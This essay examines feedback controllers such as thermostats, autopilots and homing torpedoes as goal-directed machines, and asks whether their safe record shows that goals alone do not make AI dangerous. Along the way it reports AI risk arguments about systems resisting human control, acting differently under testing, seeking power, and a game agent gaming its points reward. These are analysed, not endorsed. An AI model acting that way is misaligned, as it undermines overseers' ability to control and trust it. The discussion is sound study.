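# Feedback control systems as goal-directed technologies with a safe record

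## What a feedback controller is and in what sense it has a goal

A feedback controller is a device that measures a quantity, compares it with a target value and acts to reduce the difference. Thermostats, autopilots, guided missiles and the regulators in refineries and power stations all work this way. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued that some machines of this kind have purposes of their own. Some people now argue that because engineers have worked with goal-pursuing machines for generations, mostly safely, having goals cannot by itself be what would make an AI system dangerous. Whether feedback controllers support that argument depends on how they work and on what it means to say that a thermostat has a goal.

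### The control loop

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* (2017), a chapter of an engineering textbook, introduces the idea with a house, a gas furnace and a thermostat. A sensor in the thermostat measures the temperature of the room. The occupant chooses the temperature that the room should have, and engineers call this value the setpoint. The controller subtracts the measurement from the setpoint and so obtains the error. If the room is too cold, the controller opens the gas valve, and the furnace serves as the actuator, the part through which a controller acts. The thing under control, here the room, is the plant. (Usage varies: Pearson counts the furnace in the plant as well.)

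The warmer air then reaches the sensor, the error shrinks, and the controller responds to the new error. Acting on a measured error to reduce it is called negative feedback. A heater on a timer has no such loop, so it delivers the same heat whether the room is freezing or stifling. Engineers call this open-loop control.

Industrial plants contain many control loops with the same structure. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, describes how sensors send measurements to a controller, which uses a control algorithm and a setpoint to compute commands that valves, breakers, switches or motors carry out. Human operators choose the setpoints at a console. Loops can also be nested, with one loop supplying the setpoint of the next.

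### A heated room

Suppose a room loses 200 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside, the outside temperature is 0 °C, and the setpoint is 20 °C. The heater delivers 1,800 watts for every degree of error, up to 8 kilowatts. Engineers call this proportional control because, up to that limit, doubling the error doubles the heat.

One might expect the room to reach 20 °C. It does not, because at 20 °C the error would be zero, the heater would deliver nothing and the room would cool. The temperature T settles where the heat supplied equals the heat lost:

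1,800 × (20 − T) = 200 × T

This gives T = 18 °C. The remaining error of 2 degrees keeps the heater running at 3,600 watts, which is what the room loses at 18 °C. If someone opens a window and the losses double to 400 watts per degree, the balance becomes 1,800 × (20 − T) = 400 × T, and the room settles at about 16.4 °C, with the heater at about 6,500 watts.

A heater without feedback, fixed at 3,600 watts, would also hold the room at 18 °C while the window stayed shut, but with the window open the room would fall to 9 °C. With the feedback controller, the room cools by only 1.6 degrees, even though the controller has no sensor for windows. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter on control theory and behaviour, makes the same observation about a car's cruise control, which holds the speed against hills, headwinds, a heavy trailer or a fouled spark plug although it measures only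 speed. The car's fuel consumption varies much more than its speed. People find it natural to speak of a goal here in large part because the means change with the circumstances while the end stays nearly fixed.

A stronger response shrinks the leftover error. In this room the error is 20 / (1 + G), where G is the heater's response per degree divided by the room's loss per degree; G is 9 with the window shut and 4.5 with it open. At 18,000 watts per degree the closed room would settle within a quarter of a degree of the setpoint. But a stronger response can also make a system unstable. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, simulate proportional control of a plant that responds with a lag. As they raise the gain (the strength of the response) from 1 to 2 to 5, the steady error falls from 50% of the requested change to 33% and then 17%, but the output swings more and more. At a gain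 of 8 the system becomes unstable. An ordinary household thermostat is the extreme case of a strong response. It switches the furnace fully on just below the setpoint and fully off just above it, and the temperature cycles in a narrow band.

Integral action is another way to remove the error. The controller keeps a running total of past error and adds heat in proportion to it, say 1,000 watts for every degree-hour. In the room at 18 °C, the total at first grows by two degree-hours every hour, so the heat rises and the room warms. The total stops changing only when the error is zero. By then it is 4 degree-hours, so the integral part supplies the 4,000 watts that the room loses at 20 °C, and the proportional part contributes nothing. If the window opens, the total rises until the integral part supplies 8,000 watts. Åström and Murray prove the general result that if the control signal and the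 error both settle to constant values, the error must be zero, because a constant nonzero error would keep changing the total, and with it the control signal. The proof holds however leaky the room is, but it assumes that the system settles.

With the window open, the heater is now at exactly its limit. On a night at −5 °C the room would need 10 kilowatts, and the heater at full power could hold it only at 15 °C. A larger error no longer produces more heat, so the feedback loop is in effect broken, but the running total keeps growing. If somebody shuts the window some hours later, the controller will keep the heater at full power, and the room can climb far past 20 °C (toward 35 °C, where the heat loss would match 8 kilowatts) before the total comes back down. Engineers call this windup. In a cruise-control simulation by Åström and Murray, a steep hill drives the throttle to its limit. The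 car regains its set speed after about 20 seconds, overshoots, and takes about 15 more seconds to settle. Adding a feedback path that keeps the total from building up while the actuator is at its limit prevents the overshoot.

A controller's operating envelope is the range of conditions engineers have designed and tested it for. The open window on a very cold night is outside this controller's envelope. The setpoint stays at 20 °C the whole time, so the overheated room is not evidence of a bad goal.

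### The classification of 1943

Steam-engine governors and household thermostats were already old when the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow wrote their paper. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The predictor was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between a present and an intended state. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow then applied that analysis to machines, animals and people.

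They classify behaviour from the outside, by what goes into an object and what comes out, and deliberately ignore how the object works inside. They define behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings that an observer can detect. They divide it four times, each time keeping one part to divide further.

The first division is between active and passive behaviour. In active behaviour, the object itself supplies the energy. A thrown stone is passive, since the thrower supplied the energy, and so is a soaring bird, which uses energy that stays in the air around it.

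Rosenblueth and colleagues call active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They define a goal as a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. They deny that all machines meet this test. A roulette wheel is designed to be random. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement has no final condition. A gun also serves purposes, but it can be fired at random, so hitting a target is not part of how it works. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does meet the test, and they call its purpose intrinsic.

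The weak point in this definition is the phrase "may be interpreted". "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" concedes that the definition is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but keeps the concept of purpose on the grounds that it is useful. Its defence starts from human action. A person who decides to drink selects a purpose, and the movements follow without the person commanding particular muscles to contract by particular amounts. The paper therefore argues that purpose in voluntary action is a physiological fact rather than a matter of arbitrary interpretation. That may well be right about people, but it does not settle which machines have purposes, and the philosopher Richard Taylor soon objected that the definition rules out far too little.

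The same difficulty turns up in recent work on AI. *Agents and Devices* (2018) treats the thermostat as a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from a system's behaviour or internal states. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) is more sympathetic to the 1943 paper, in which goal-directedness depends on a structure that lets the system sense a gap between its current and target states and act to reduce it.

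That view rests on the third division, between purposeful behaviour with feedback and without it. Feedback here means negative feedback. When an amplifier returns part of its output with the same sign as its input, the returned signal adds to the input and corrects nothing. In a homing torpedo, signals from the target restrain movements that would otherwise carry the torpedo too far. A snake's strike at a frog has no feedback in this sense, because the strike is over before anything the snake sees could change it. A machine that is set to run into a lamp but cannot detect light has no feedback either. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" still counts this machine as purposeful, but it is hard to see what separates it from an aimed gun, which the paper excludes one step earlier.

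Attributing a goal to a feedback system is easier to justify, because the error is a physical quantity that an engineer can measure. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback, and remark that this makes the word more precise. A thermostat's target temperature already exists as a dial position or a voltage, so no future event has to cause a present one. A goal in this restricted sense, a final condition toward which negative feedback steers behaviour, can be called a cybernetic goal.

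The fourth division in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is between behavior that involves prediction and behavior that does not. An amoeba simply follows the source of a stimulus. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be, which is first-order prediction because the cat extrapolates one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must also foresee the stone's path. Slings and bows require higher orders. Both the senses and the nervous system limit prediction. According to the paper, a bloodhound on a trail predicts nothing, because smell conveys distance but not direction of travel. The paper also suggests that a rat or a dog probably cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that people may be capable of much higher orders.

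### How feedback can miss its goal

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) warns that feedback can make a machine miss its goal. Its example is a machine that steers toward a moving light. When the light shifts, the machine turns after it and overshoots. The light then strikes it more strongly from the other side, so it turns back harder and overshoots again. The swings grow until the machine misses the light. The paper compares this with the movements of patients who have damage to the cerebellum, at the lower back of the brain. Such a patient sits normally at rest, but when the patient is asked to lift a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings in wider and wider arcs as the glass approaches, and the water spills. From this likeness, the paper conjectures that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

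Delay can make a controller's corrections increase the error. Suppose that the heater in the room warms a thick concrete floor, which takes an hour to pass the heat on. When the sensor registers 20 °C, the heater shuts off, but the floor still holds enough heat to warm the room well past that temperature. The floor then cools too far, and when the controller turns the heater back on, the heat again arrives late. A correction that comes half a cycle late pushes the temperature in the direction it is already moving. If the correction is also strong enough, each swing is larger than the last, until the heater reaches its limits. Feedback that was designed to be negative has become positive at the frequency of those swings. To prevent this, engineers add damping, which makes the swings die away. One way is to make the controller respond to how fast the error is changing as well as to its size,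 so that it eases off before the room reaches the target temperature.

The astronomer George Airy had met the problem a century earlier. He wanted a governor to turn his telescope steadily against the earth's rotation, but under some conditions the machine "became perfectly wild", as Pearson quotes him. James Clerk Maxwell published the first systematic analysis of this instability in 1868.

The machine that chases the light has the goal its designer intended. Its sensor works and every correction points toward the light, but the machine still misses. Accidents with controllers can come from faults like this one, so an accident does not show that the controller's goal was dangerous.

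### Four devices in the scheme

The 1943 paper does not mention thermostats, but they fit its classification fairly well. A thermostat, furnace and fuel together supply their own energy, and the error drives the furnace. A simple thermostat does not predict, so it belongs in the same class as the amoeba. Unlike a torpedo, which is finished when it hits its target, a thermostat has to maintain a condition indefinitely. Engineers call a device with a constant setpoint a regulator, and one that follows a changing reference a servo.

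The thermostat also shows that a cybernetic goal is about the sensor's reading. Feedback reduces the difference between that reading and the setpoint, but the reading may stop matching what people care about. According to Pearson, one of the textbook's authors installed new ovens against the other side of the wall that holds the thermostat, and when dinner is in the oven on a cold day, he freezes in his study. The same chapter tells of a new worker in a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a temperature reading below 300 degrees. His supervisor found him holding the thermometer under a cold tap while the batch overheated.

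An autopilot has several loops of the same kind. Kumar (2017), in course notes on flight control, describes the early Sperry autopilot, which sensed the aircraft's attitude with counter-rotating gyroscopes. Errors in attitude worked mechanical switches, which drove pneumatic servos that moved the elevators and ailerons. This held the attitude by feedback, without prediction. Wiley Post used one version on his solo flight round the world in 1933. A modern autopilot can also follow a changing reference, such as the landing path marked by a radio signal from the runway.

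A homing missile is an airborne version of the paper's torpedo. It belongs in the amoeba's class if it steers for the target's present position, and in the cat's if it steers for the point where their paths will meet. The wartime predictor had a harder task than either kind of missile because it had to allow for the flight of the shell as well as the aircraft, just as someone throwing a stone at a moving target must allow for the flight of the stone.

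Most industrial controllers are simple. Åström and Murray cite a survey of over 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical works and paper mills, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative. The derivative term extends the recent trend of the error in a straight line, which counts as a modest kind of prediction. Most users leave it out. In more than 100 boiler-turbine units in the Chinese province of Guangdong, 94.4% of controllers had only the proportional and integral terms. Åström and Hägglund (2020) point out in *PID Control* that these two terms involve no prediction. Advanced controllers predict with a mathematical model of the plant. Such a model is a small example of a world model, an internal representation that predicts the results of actions, but it covers only a particular plant, such as a boiler or a distillation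 column.

### What the goal is, and who supplies it

The four divisions classify how an object behaves on the way to its goal, not what the goal is. They therefore put a thermostat and a simple homing torpedo in the same class, though one keeps a bedroom warm and the other sinks a ship. This is a serious gap when assessing danger, and two further notions help to fill it. The breadth of a goal is how much of the world and how long a stretch of time it concerns, and whether anything can fully satisfy it. The thermostat's goal is narrow in all these respects, since it concerns one reading at the present moment and is fully satisfied when the error is zero. General competence is the ability to find effective means across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. The thermostat has almost none. If the gas runs out, it keeps the valve open as the error grows and does nothing to get more gas.

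Ordering gas would be an instrumental subgoal, meaning a goal pursued because it helps to reach another goal. The usual examples are access, resources and continued operation. In nested industrial loops, one loop meets its own setpoint by supplying a setpoint to another. The second setpoint can look like a subgoal, but it exists because engineers chose to connect the loops that way, not because the outer loop computed that doing so would be useful.

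People also set the controller's top-level goal. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* regards this as the main difference between engineered controllers and living ones. A driver can change the cruise control's target speed with a button, but nobody can set the driver's own goal this way, and the driver may read the speed limit and ignore it. Being able to set a controller's goal is a safeguard only if people set it to what they want and can change it in time. Wiener himself later warned about fast machines that escape such intervention, in a 1960 passage quoted in *The Virtuous Machine* (2018).

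Being able to set the goal with a dial also depends on how people built the device. The designers of an ordinary controller write the rule that turns error into action, and they know which signal carries the setpoint. Some newer thermostats learn the setpoint from the occupants' habits, but the control loop stays the same. When a system's behaviour is itself learned from data or reward, no designer has written the rule, and there may be no single signal inside that anyone could identify as the goal or turn down.

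## The argument that goals alone do not make a technology dangerous

People who expect little trouble from AI often point out that societies have, on the whole, learned to live with earlier technologies. A common reply is that this record is a poor guide to AI because AI systems will pursue goals, which earlier technologies did not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) makes a version of this reply, warning that giving power to AI may take it away from people and that "other technologies do not actively try to resist our attempts to mitigate their effects". At Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari called AI an agent and not just another tool. He compared it to a knife that could decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*.

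The online essay *AGI isn't just a technology* comes closest to stating the whole reply. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with roughly human abilities in all areas.) According to the essay, technologies do what people designed them to do, apart from accidents and side effects such as boiler explosions and the spread of misinformation online. The essay grants that such effects could even threaten humanity's future, but considers them less dangerous than a system that becomes smarter than people and tries to kill them.

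None of these authors says outright that past technologies were safe because they had no goals. Taken literally, that would be a strange claim, since boilers have no goals and have killed people. *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of work by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, mentions nuclear waste as a similar passive risk. The claim makes sense only if "safe" means that no machine has worked against people in pursuit of its own goal, for instance by evading their attempts to stop it. The rest of this section uses "danger" in that narrow sense. A torpedo that sinks its intended target does great harm, but it is not dangerous in this sense.

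### The counterexample, premise by premise

Feedback controllers look like a counterexample to the claim. In its strongest form the argument runs as follows.

1. Feedback controllers have goals.
2. People have relied on such machines for generations and in very large numbers, in homes, aircraft and chemical plants.
3. Controllers have failed, sometimes fatally, but no controller is known to have worked against its users in order to reach its setpoint.
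4. If a goal were enough to make a machine dangerous, so large a record would contain cases of it.
5. Therefore a goal is not enough to make a machine dangerous.
6. Therefore, if advanced AI is dangerous, part of the reason must be something that controllers lack. The likeliest candidates are broad goals and general competence.

No published work seems to set out this whole argument, though its parts are easy to find separately. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow claimed that some feedback machines have goals, and Steven Pinker, writing about Wiener's later work, likewise describes cybernetics as concerned with governing goal-directed systems. Grey and Segerie do not discuss thermostats, but they define agency as observable behaviour that keeps steering outcomes toward a target despite obstacles. A cruise control that holds its speed up a hill appears to meet that definition. *When Intelligence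 Becomes Agency*, however, classes a thermostat as a "delegated system" rather than an agent, because it only compares the temperature with its setpoint. If that is right, the argument fails at its first step. The rest of this section grants that step in order to examine the remaining ones.

Grey and Segerie also defend the intermediate conclusion. They write that agency "isn't inherently risky" and that danger arises when goal-directed behaviour combines with other capabilities. Their examples are deception, which would let an agent run a long campaign of manipulation, and situational awareness, which would let it behave differently during testing than in use. They reach this view without mentioning controllers. Their view is compatible with their contrast between AI and other technologies, because an agent needs more than a goal to resist human control.

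Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) support the final step in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, where they attribute the danger to the combination of agency and superhuman capabilities. They also suggest reducing the danger without removing the agent's goal, by restricting its knowledge to one domain, limiting what it can do, and letting it plan only a short way ahead.

Wiener helped to establish that machines can have goals, but he did not conclude that the goals were harmless. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, recalls that in 1960 he located the risk in "the purpose put into the machine", which people might fail to match to what they really want. The argument from controllers is consistent with his view, because it shows at most that a goal is not enough to make a machine dangerous, and a dangerous machine may still need one.

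### Three views of what goals contribute

One could hold any of three views about how goals bear on danger:

- Goals suffice for danger.
- Goals contribute to danger only together with breadth and competence.
- Goals play no part in danger.

It is hard to find anyone who defends the view that goals alone make a technology dangerous. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, discusses the standard argument for existential risk from AI as the philosophers Müller and Cannon formalised it. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The argument therefore depends on great competence as well as goals. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, likewise worries about agents "much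 more intelligent than us" whose objectives are problematic.

An AI system that sought power would also need a way to get it. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophe by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), describes three routes: the system might be extremely capable at tasks useful for gaining power, many copies might cooperate, or people might hand over power because the systems are useful. Thermostats are numerous, but they do not cooperate, and a thermostat can use power only to switch a furnace. People do give controllers power over aircraft and chemical plants, which makes failures serious, but the controllers cannot use that power to get more.

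In a later essay, Carlsmith breaks the requirement of a broad goal and general competence into more exact conditions. To seek power in the way people fear, an AI system must choose among plans, act on its choice and understand the world well enough to see what power would be good for. A thermostat does not choose among plans, so it fails the first condition. The system must also care about results far enough ahead to have time to gain power and use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help. Finally, the system must judge seeking power to be better than the alternatives, after weighing the chance of failure and whatever it dislikes about the steps involved. Carlsmith expects AI development to meet the conditions on planning and motivation more or less by default, but finds it much less clear that the last condition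 will hold. On this account, a broad goal and general competence are necessary for danger but do not guarantee it.

*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post on theoretical computer science, comes close to saying that goals play no part in making a technology dangerous. It argues that a computer follows instructions, and that when AI seems to behave in a goal-directed way, this is a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency. Its author worries more that people will use AI maliciously or trust it when they shouldn't. But if training has produced a system that steers toward a result and finds ways around obstacles, that system is a problem for the people in its way, whether or not it "wants" anything. Eric Drexler, as Bales and colleagues report his position, argues that advanced AI need not have goals and that people would do well to build it without them. His position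 can look similar to the post's, but his advice would be odd if goals made no difference.

If a technology needs a goal, breadth and competence together to be dangerous, then lacking any one of them is enough to make it safe. A hammer cannot work against a carpenter because it has no goal. A thermostat does have a goal, but it could not find a way to work against the people in the house. So "it was safe because it had no goals" may explain why hammers were safe, but not thermostats. The argument from controllers refutes that claim as a general account of past technology, but it does little to weaken *AGI isn’t just a technology*. That essay reserves the term "full agency" for something that pursues goals and also chooses its own subgoals, such as stopping people from interfering, which thermostats do not do.

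### What a safe record can show

A rough calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much we can learn from the safety record of controllers. Suppose we start by assigning each of the three views a probability of one third. If goals were enough to make a technology dangerous, so many machines over so many years would almost surely have caused some trouble, so we assign a safe record a probability of 0.01 on that view. If goals also need breadth and competence to be dangerous, we would expect a safe record from controllers, which have neither, so we assign it 0.95. A safe record is equally likely if goals play no part in danger, so we assign it 0.95 on that view too.

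Bayes' rule tells this person to multiply each starting probability by the probability of the record on that view, and then divide by the total:

- Goals suffice: ⅓ × 0.01 ≈ 0.003, which becomes about 0.5%.
- Goals need breadth and competence: ⅓ × 0.95 ≈ 0.317, which becomes about 49.7%.
- Goals play no part: ⅓ × 0.95 ≈ 0.317, which becomes about 49.7%.

The view that goals suffice becomes very unlikely, while the other two remain equally likely. Better statistics on thermostats would not help to choose between those two, because both imply the same thing about thermostats. Starting from different opinions does not help either. Someone who initially gives the three views probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30% ends at about 0.1%, 66.6% and 33.3%, and still thinks the second view is twice as likely as the third.

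The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that, if goals alone made a technology dangerous, the probability of a safe record would be only 0.01. Goals may be dangerous in themselves, and engineers may have controlled the danger with limits, alarms and off switches. A safe record would then be much less surprising. If its probability were 0.5, the view that goals are enough would have a probability of about 21%, and the other two views about 40% each. The record is therefore strong evidence against that view only if good engineering could not have hidden the danger.

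Separating the two surviving views would require comparing equally competent systems that have different goals. Suppose one group of highly capable systems pursued broad goals while another only answered questions, and after some years the first group had caused no more trouble than the second. Suppose also that this result had a probability of 0.2 on the view that goals need breadth and competence to be dangerous, and 0.8 on the view that goals play no part. Someone who started with 50% confidence in each view would then have 20% in the first and 80% in the second. Controllers cannot provide this comparison because none of them is generally competent.

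### Where past technology has a record

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) treats the complexity of an agent's goals and the generality of its abilities as separate dimensions. Goal complexity there refers to how demanding a goal the agent can handle, which is closer to competence than to breadth. A table for this section's question therefore needs different rows.

| | Narrow competence | General competence |
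|---|---|---|
| **No goal** | Filled: hammers, bridges, clocks | Empty in the past; AI systems that only answer questions come nearest today |
| **Narrow goal** | Filled: thermostats, autopilots, homing torpedoes | Empty in the past; AI agents with limited tasks have begun to enter it |
| **Broad goal** | Nearly empty: game programs with an open-ended score come nearest | No past machine; people are here |

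The cell for broad goals and narrow competence is awkward to fill, because a goal can be broad in one respect and narrow in another. Bales and colleagues describe a program whose designers wanted it to win a boat race in a video game but rewarded it for points. It steered in circles, collecting points again and again. Its goal was broad in one respect, because it could never be fully satisfied, but it concerned only that game.

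Systems with general competence have only recently begun to appear. AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals* cites OpenAI's Operator, which types, clicks and scrolls in a web browser, as an example of increasingly agent-like AI. Carlsmith thinks that existing AI agents already meet many of his conditions on planning and motivation. Their behavior is evidence about generally competent systems, but it is not part of the safety record of feedback controllers.

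Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, in an interview summarised in TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, calls the combination of intelligence, generality and autonomy "something that we haven't seen before" and says that only humans have it at present. That puts people in the bottom right-hand cell, where the record is mixed. Most people live peacefully with their neighbours, which Carlsmith credits to both upbringing and the difficulty of getting away with crimes. But Bales and colleagues point out that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity.

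In the table, hammers and advanced AI differ in goal, breadth of goal and competence all at once, so nobody can tell from comparing them directly which difference matters. Comparing a hammer with a thermostat is cleaner, because competence stays low while a narrow goal is added, and no danger of the relevant kind appears. But this shows only the effect of adding a narrow goal to a machine with little competence. The same addition could have a much larger effect in a highly competent machine. Statisticians call this an interaction between two factors, and one cannot estimate it from data in which one of the factors never varies.

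### A different reason to distrust the record

Someone who distrusted the old record because past technologies had no goals should now distrust it because past technologies, including those with goals, lacked broad goals and general competence. The practical conclusion for general AI is nearly the same. If ten million thermostats of one type have run without a certain failure, one can be about 95% confident that the failure affects fewer than three in ten million of them. The standard rule for a record with no failures is to divide three by the number of independent trials. A type of machine that nobody has built has had no trials, so the rule sets no limit on its failure rate.

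*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) applied this reasoning to AI. It described the AI systems of its day as too limited in capability and scope to threaten human existence, and warned that safety techniques that worked on them might fail on more powerful systems and leave people with a false sense of security.

In *But AI is Different*, a pseudonymous post written with help from an AI model, AgentMa (2026) accuses people who worry about AI of habitually swapping one reason for another while keeping the same conclusion. AgentMa calls this "disanalogy on demand" and says that these people answer every reassuring historical comparison by finding a new way in which AI is different, so no evidence can ever count against them.

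The charge has some force against anyone who based the whole argument on goals. It has less force against the appeal to competence, because nobody introduced that appeal to explain away thermostats. Häggström traces it back to Alan Turing, who expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and eventually take control. The appeal to breadth and competence can also be tested against evidence, because examples of the missing combinations are starting to appear. If generally competent agents with broad goals ran for many years without working against people, and engineering could not explain it, those who blame the combination would have to reconsider. If they responded by citing yet another difference, AgentMa's charge would apply to them.

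The safety record of feedback control systems is most useful to people who build similar systems. Keep the Future Human, an essay arguing against building AGI, calls for a halt to systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. It ranks autonomous systems that are not general among the least problematic kinds, and autopilots belong to this group. Bengio and colleagues say the leading AI companies are trying to build agents that can pursue goals across almost every task a person can do. The record of autopilots offers very little guidance about such agents.

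## The objection that a thermostat has no goal in the relevant sense

The argument from controllers starts from the claim that feedback controllers have goals. One can reject this claim and still agree with engineers about everything a controller does. An engineer can fully explain a simple thermostat as a metal strip that bends as it cools and closes an electrical contact. The thermostat's goal may be only a figure of speech, as when people say that water seeks its own level. If so, thermostats are like hammers and clocks, and no past machine had goals. The safe record of controllers would then be no evidence about systems that do have goals, and those who think earlier technologies were safe because they had no goals could keep their view.

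### The exchange of 1950

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) raised an early version of this objection, arguing that the 1943 definitions were too broad. They count any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so, he noted, a motionless object "behaves" whenever things move around it. A rock in a stream would count as behaving. The definition of purpose is just as broad, and would include even a clockwork toy that runs into a wall and stays there. Taylor's own example was a compass needle, which returns to north whenever something disturbs it.

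Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They classed the compass needle's movement as passive, but conceded that it seemed desirable to regard it as purposeful, with the resting position as its goal. This was a large concession, because in the 1943 scheme only active behaviour could be purposeful. It also helps the objector, because if a compass needle has a goal, nobody who worries about AI can have meant "goal" in so weak a sense.

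Von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, points out that the earth's magnetic field alone determines where a compass needle comes to rest, just as the wind determines the direction of a weather vane. A feedback controller compares an incoming signal with a reference value of its own. At 18 °C, a thermostat set to 20 °C turns the furnace on, while one set to 16 °C leaves it off. Von Glasersfeld thinks Taylor overlooked this because he described feedback only as the effects of a mechanism's behaviour acting back on the mechanism. A thermostat therefore differs physically from a compass, and its goal is more than a figure of speech, though whether it resembles a person's goal remains open.

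Rosenblueth and Wiener's best argument that a thermostat has a goal in the relevant sense is an example quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback control. A car follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener ask what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sensors and controls, rather than a human driver, were steering it.

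The man has to run whether a driver or a mechanism steers the car. But one can agree that the two cars move alike and still think that only the driver wants the man dead. The cars' movements would also soon differ. If the man went into a house, a driver might wait outside, follow him in on foot or come back the next day, whereas a simple steering mechanism would push the car against the wall.

In a rejoinder, Taylor accepted one criticism, that he had attacked the 1943 account without offering his own. He proposed that behaviour is purposeful when an agent desires something and acts in a way that it believes will bring it about. He used "belief" broadly. If a chair collapses under a man, we can say he believed it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. Taylor also noted that the philosopher R. B. Perry had reviewed nearly the same thesis as Rosenblueth and Wiener's in 1917, in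 a paper whose examples included thermostats and steam-engine governors.

By Taylor's standard a thermostat has no purpose, because it has neither beliefs nor desires. But he uses "belief" broadly, which makes this position harder to maintain. If a man can believe something about a chair without thinking of it, it is unclear why a thermostat can't believe that the room is cold. A good answer is that the man has thousands of other beliefs, about chairs, floors and his own weight, which together explain what he does. But this answer makes the difference between the man and the thermostat look like one of degree.

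### Seeking what does not exist

Taylor also objected that people can seek things that do not exist. Alchemists spent their lives looking for the philosopher's stone. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had written that attaining a goal requires "some signals from the goal", and a stone that does not exist sends no signals. In *Thoughts on Teleology* (1958), the philosopher Israel Scheffler discussed this as the problem of the missing goal-object.

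On the 1943 account, a homing torpedo launched into an empty sea has no goal because it receives no signals from a ship, though its mechanism is exactly what it would be with a ship in range. The claim that a thermostat has a goal is easier to defend. Following the control theorist William Powers, von Glasersfeld places the goal in the reference value, which exists inside the device in the present. On a night when the heater is too weak to bring the room to 20 °C, the thermostat still has its setpoint and still acts on the error, even though the room never reaches that temperature.

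This defence works, but it also shows how little the thermostat's goal contains. The reference is one value on a scale that the sensor already measures. The alchemist had an idea of something nobody had ever seen, and he could reason about where to look for it and when to give up. Von Glasersfeld compares devices whose users set the reference with a prisoner plotting an escape. The prisoner builds his own picture of life outside from his experience and then works out intermediate steps.

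### Differences of degree

The philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that there must be a sharp line between the thermostat and the prisoner. He held that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent that has them is a useful way to predict its behaviour, an approach he called the intentional stance. *Agents and Devices* reports his view that a thermostat is the simplest artefact to which this stance can be applied. A falling stone does not qualify, because saying that it "wants to reach the ground" does not explain its curved path, while Newton's laws predict the whole path.

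In *True Believers*, Dennett argues that any beliefs a thermostat has would have little to do with heat in particular, since the same mechanism with a different sensor could regulate the water in a tank. He then imagines gradually giving the thermostat a second way to detect the temperature, a kind of eye that can recognise shivering occupants, and some control over buying fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other situations the mechanism would fit, so it becomes more reasonable to say that its states are about this house and its temperature. Dennett sees no step at which real beliefs suddenly appear.

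Dennett thought thermostats and minds differ in degree, but so greatly that we can learn very little about the inner workings of a complex system from those of a simple one. Unlike some people, he therefore did not take thermostats to be good evidence about minds. A candle and a forest fire also differ in degree, and a household's having used candles safely for years is no reason to be relaxed about forest fires.

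Other philosophers tried to eliminate the question by translating words such as "goal" into ordinary causal language. Simon (1976), in *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness*, observed that most philosophers who had worked on such words had taken this approach. A successful translation would not help the objector, because if it worked for people as well as thermostats, the goals of both would be equally real.

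### Three formal tests

Researchers in AI have tried to replace these intuitions with calculations. Their tests are easier to compare if we change the heated room from earlier in the report. Suppose someone secretly rewires the heater so that it cools the room. With the room at 18 °C and the setpoint at 20 °C, the controller calls for heat, the room gets colder, and the controller calls for more. With 8 kilowatts of cooling and an outside temperature of 0 °C, the room would cool toward −40 °C, with the controller still calling for full heat.

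**Agents and devices.** The test in *Agents and Devices* compares two kinds of explanation for a record of behaviour. A device is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent is a system that mostly picks the best action for some goal. The observer gives each kind a starting probability of one half, works out how probable each makes the observed actions, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

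Here A is the probability of the actions if the system is an agent, averaged over possible goals, and D is their probability if it is a device, averaged over possible rules.

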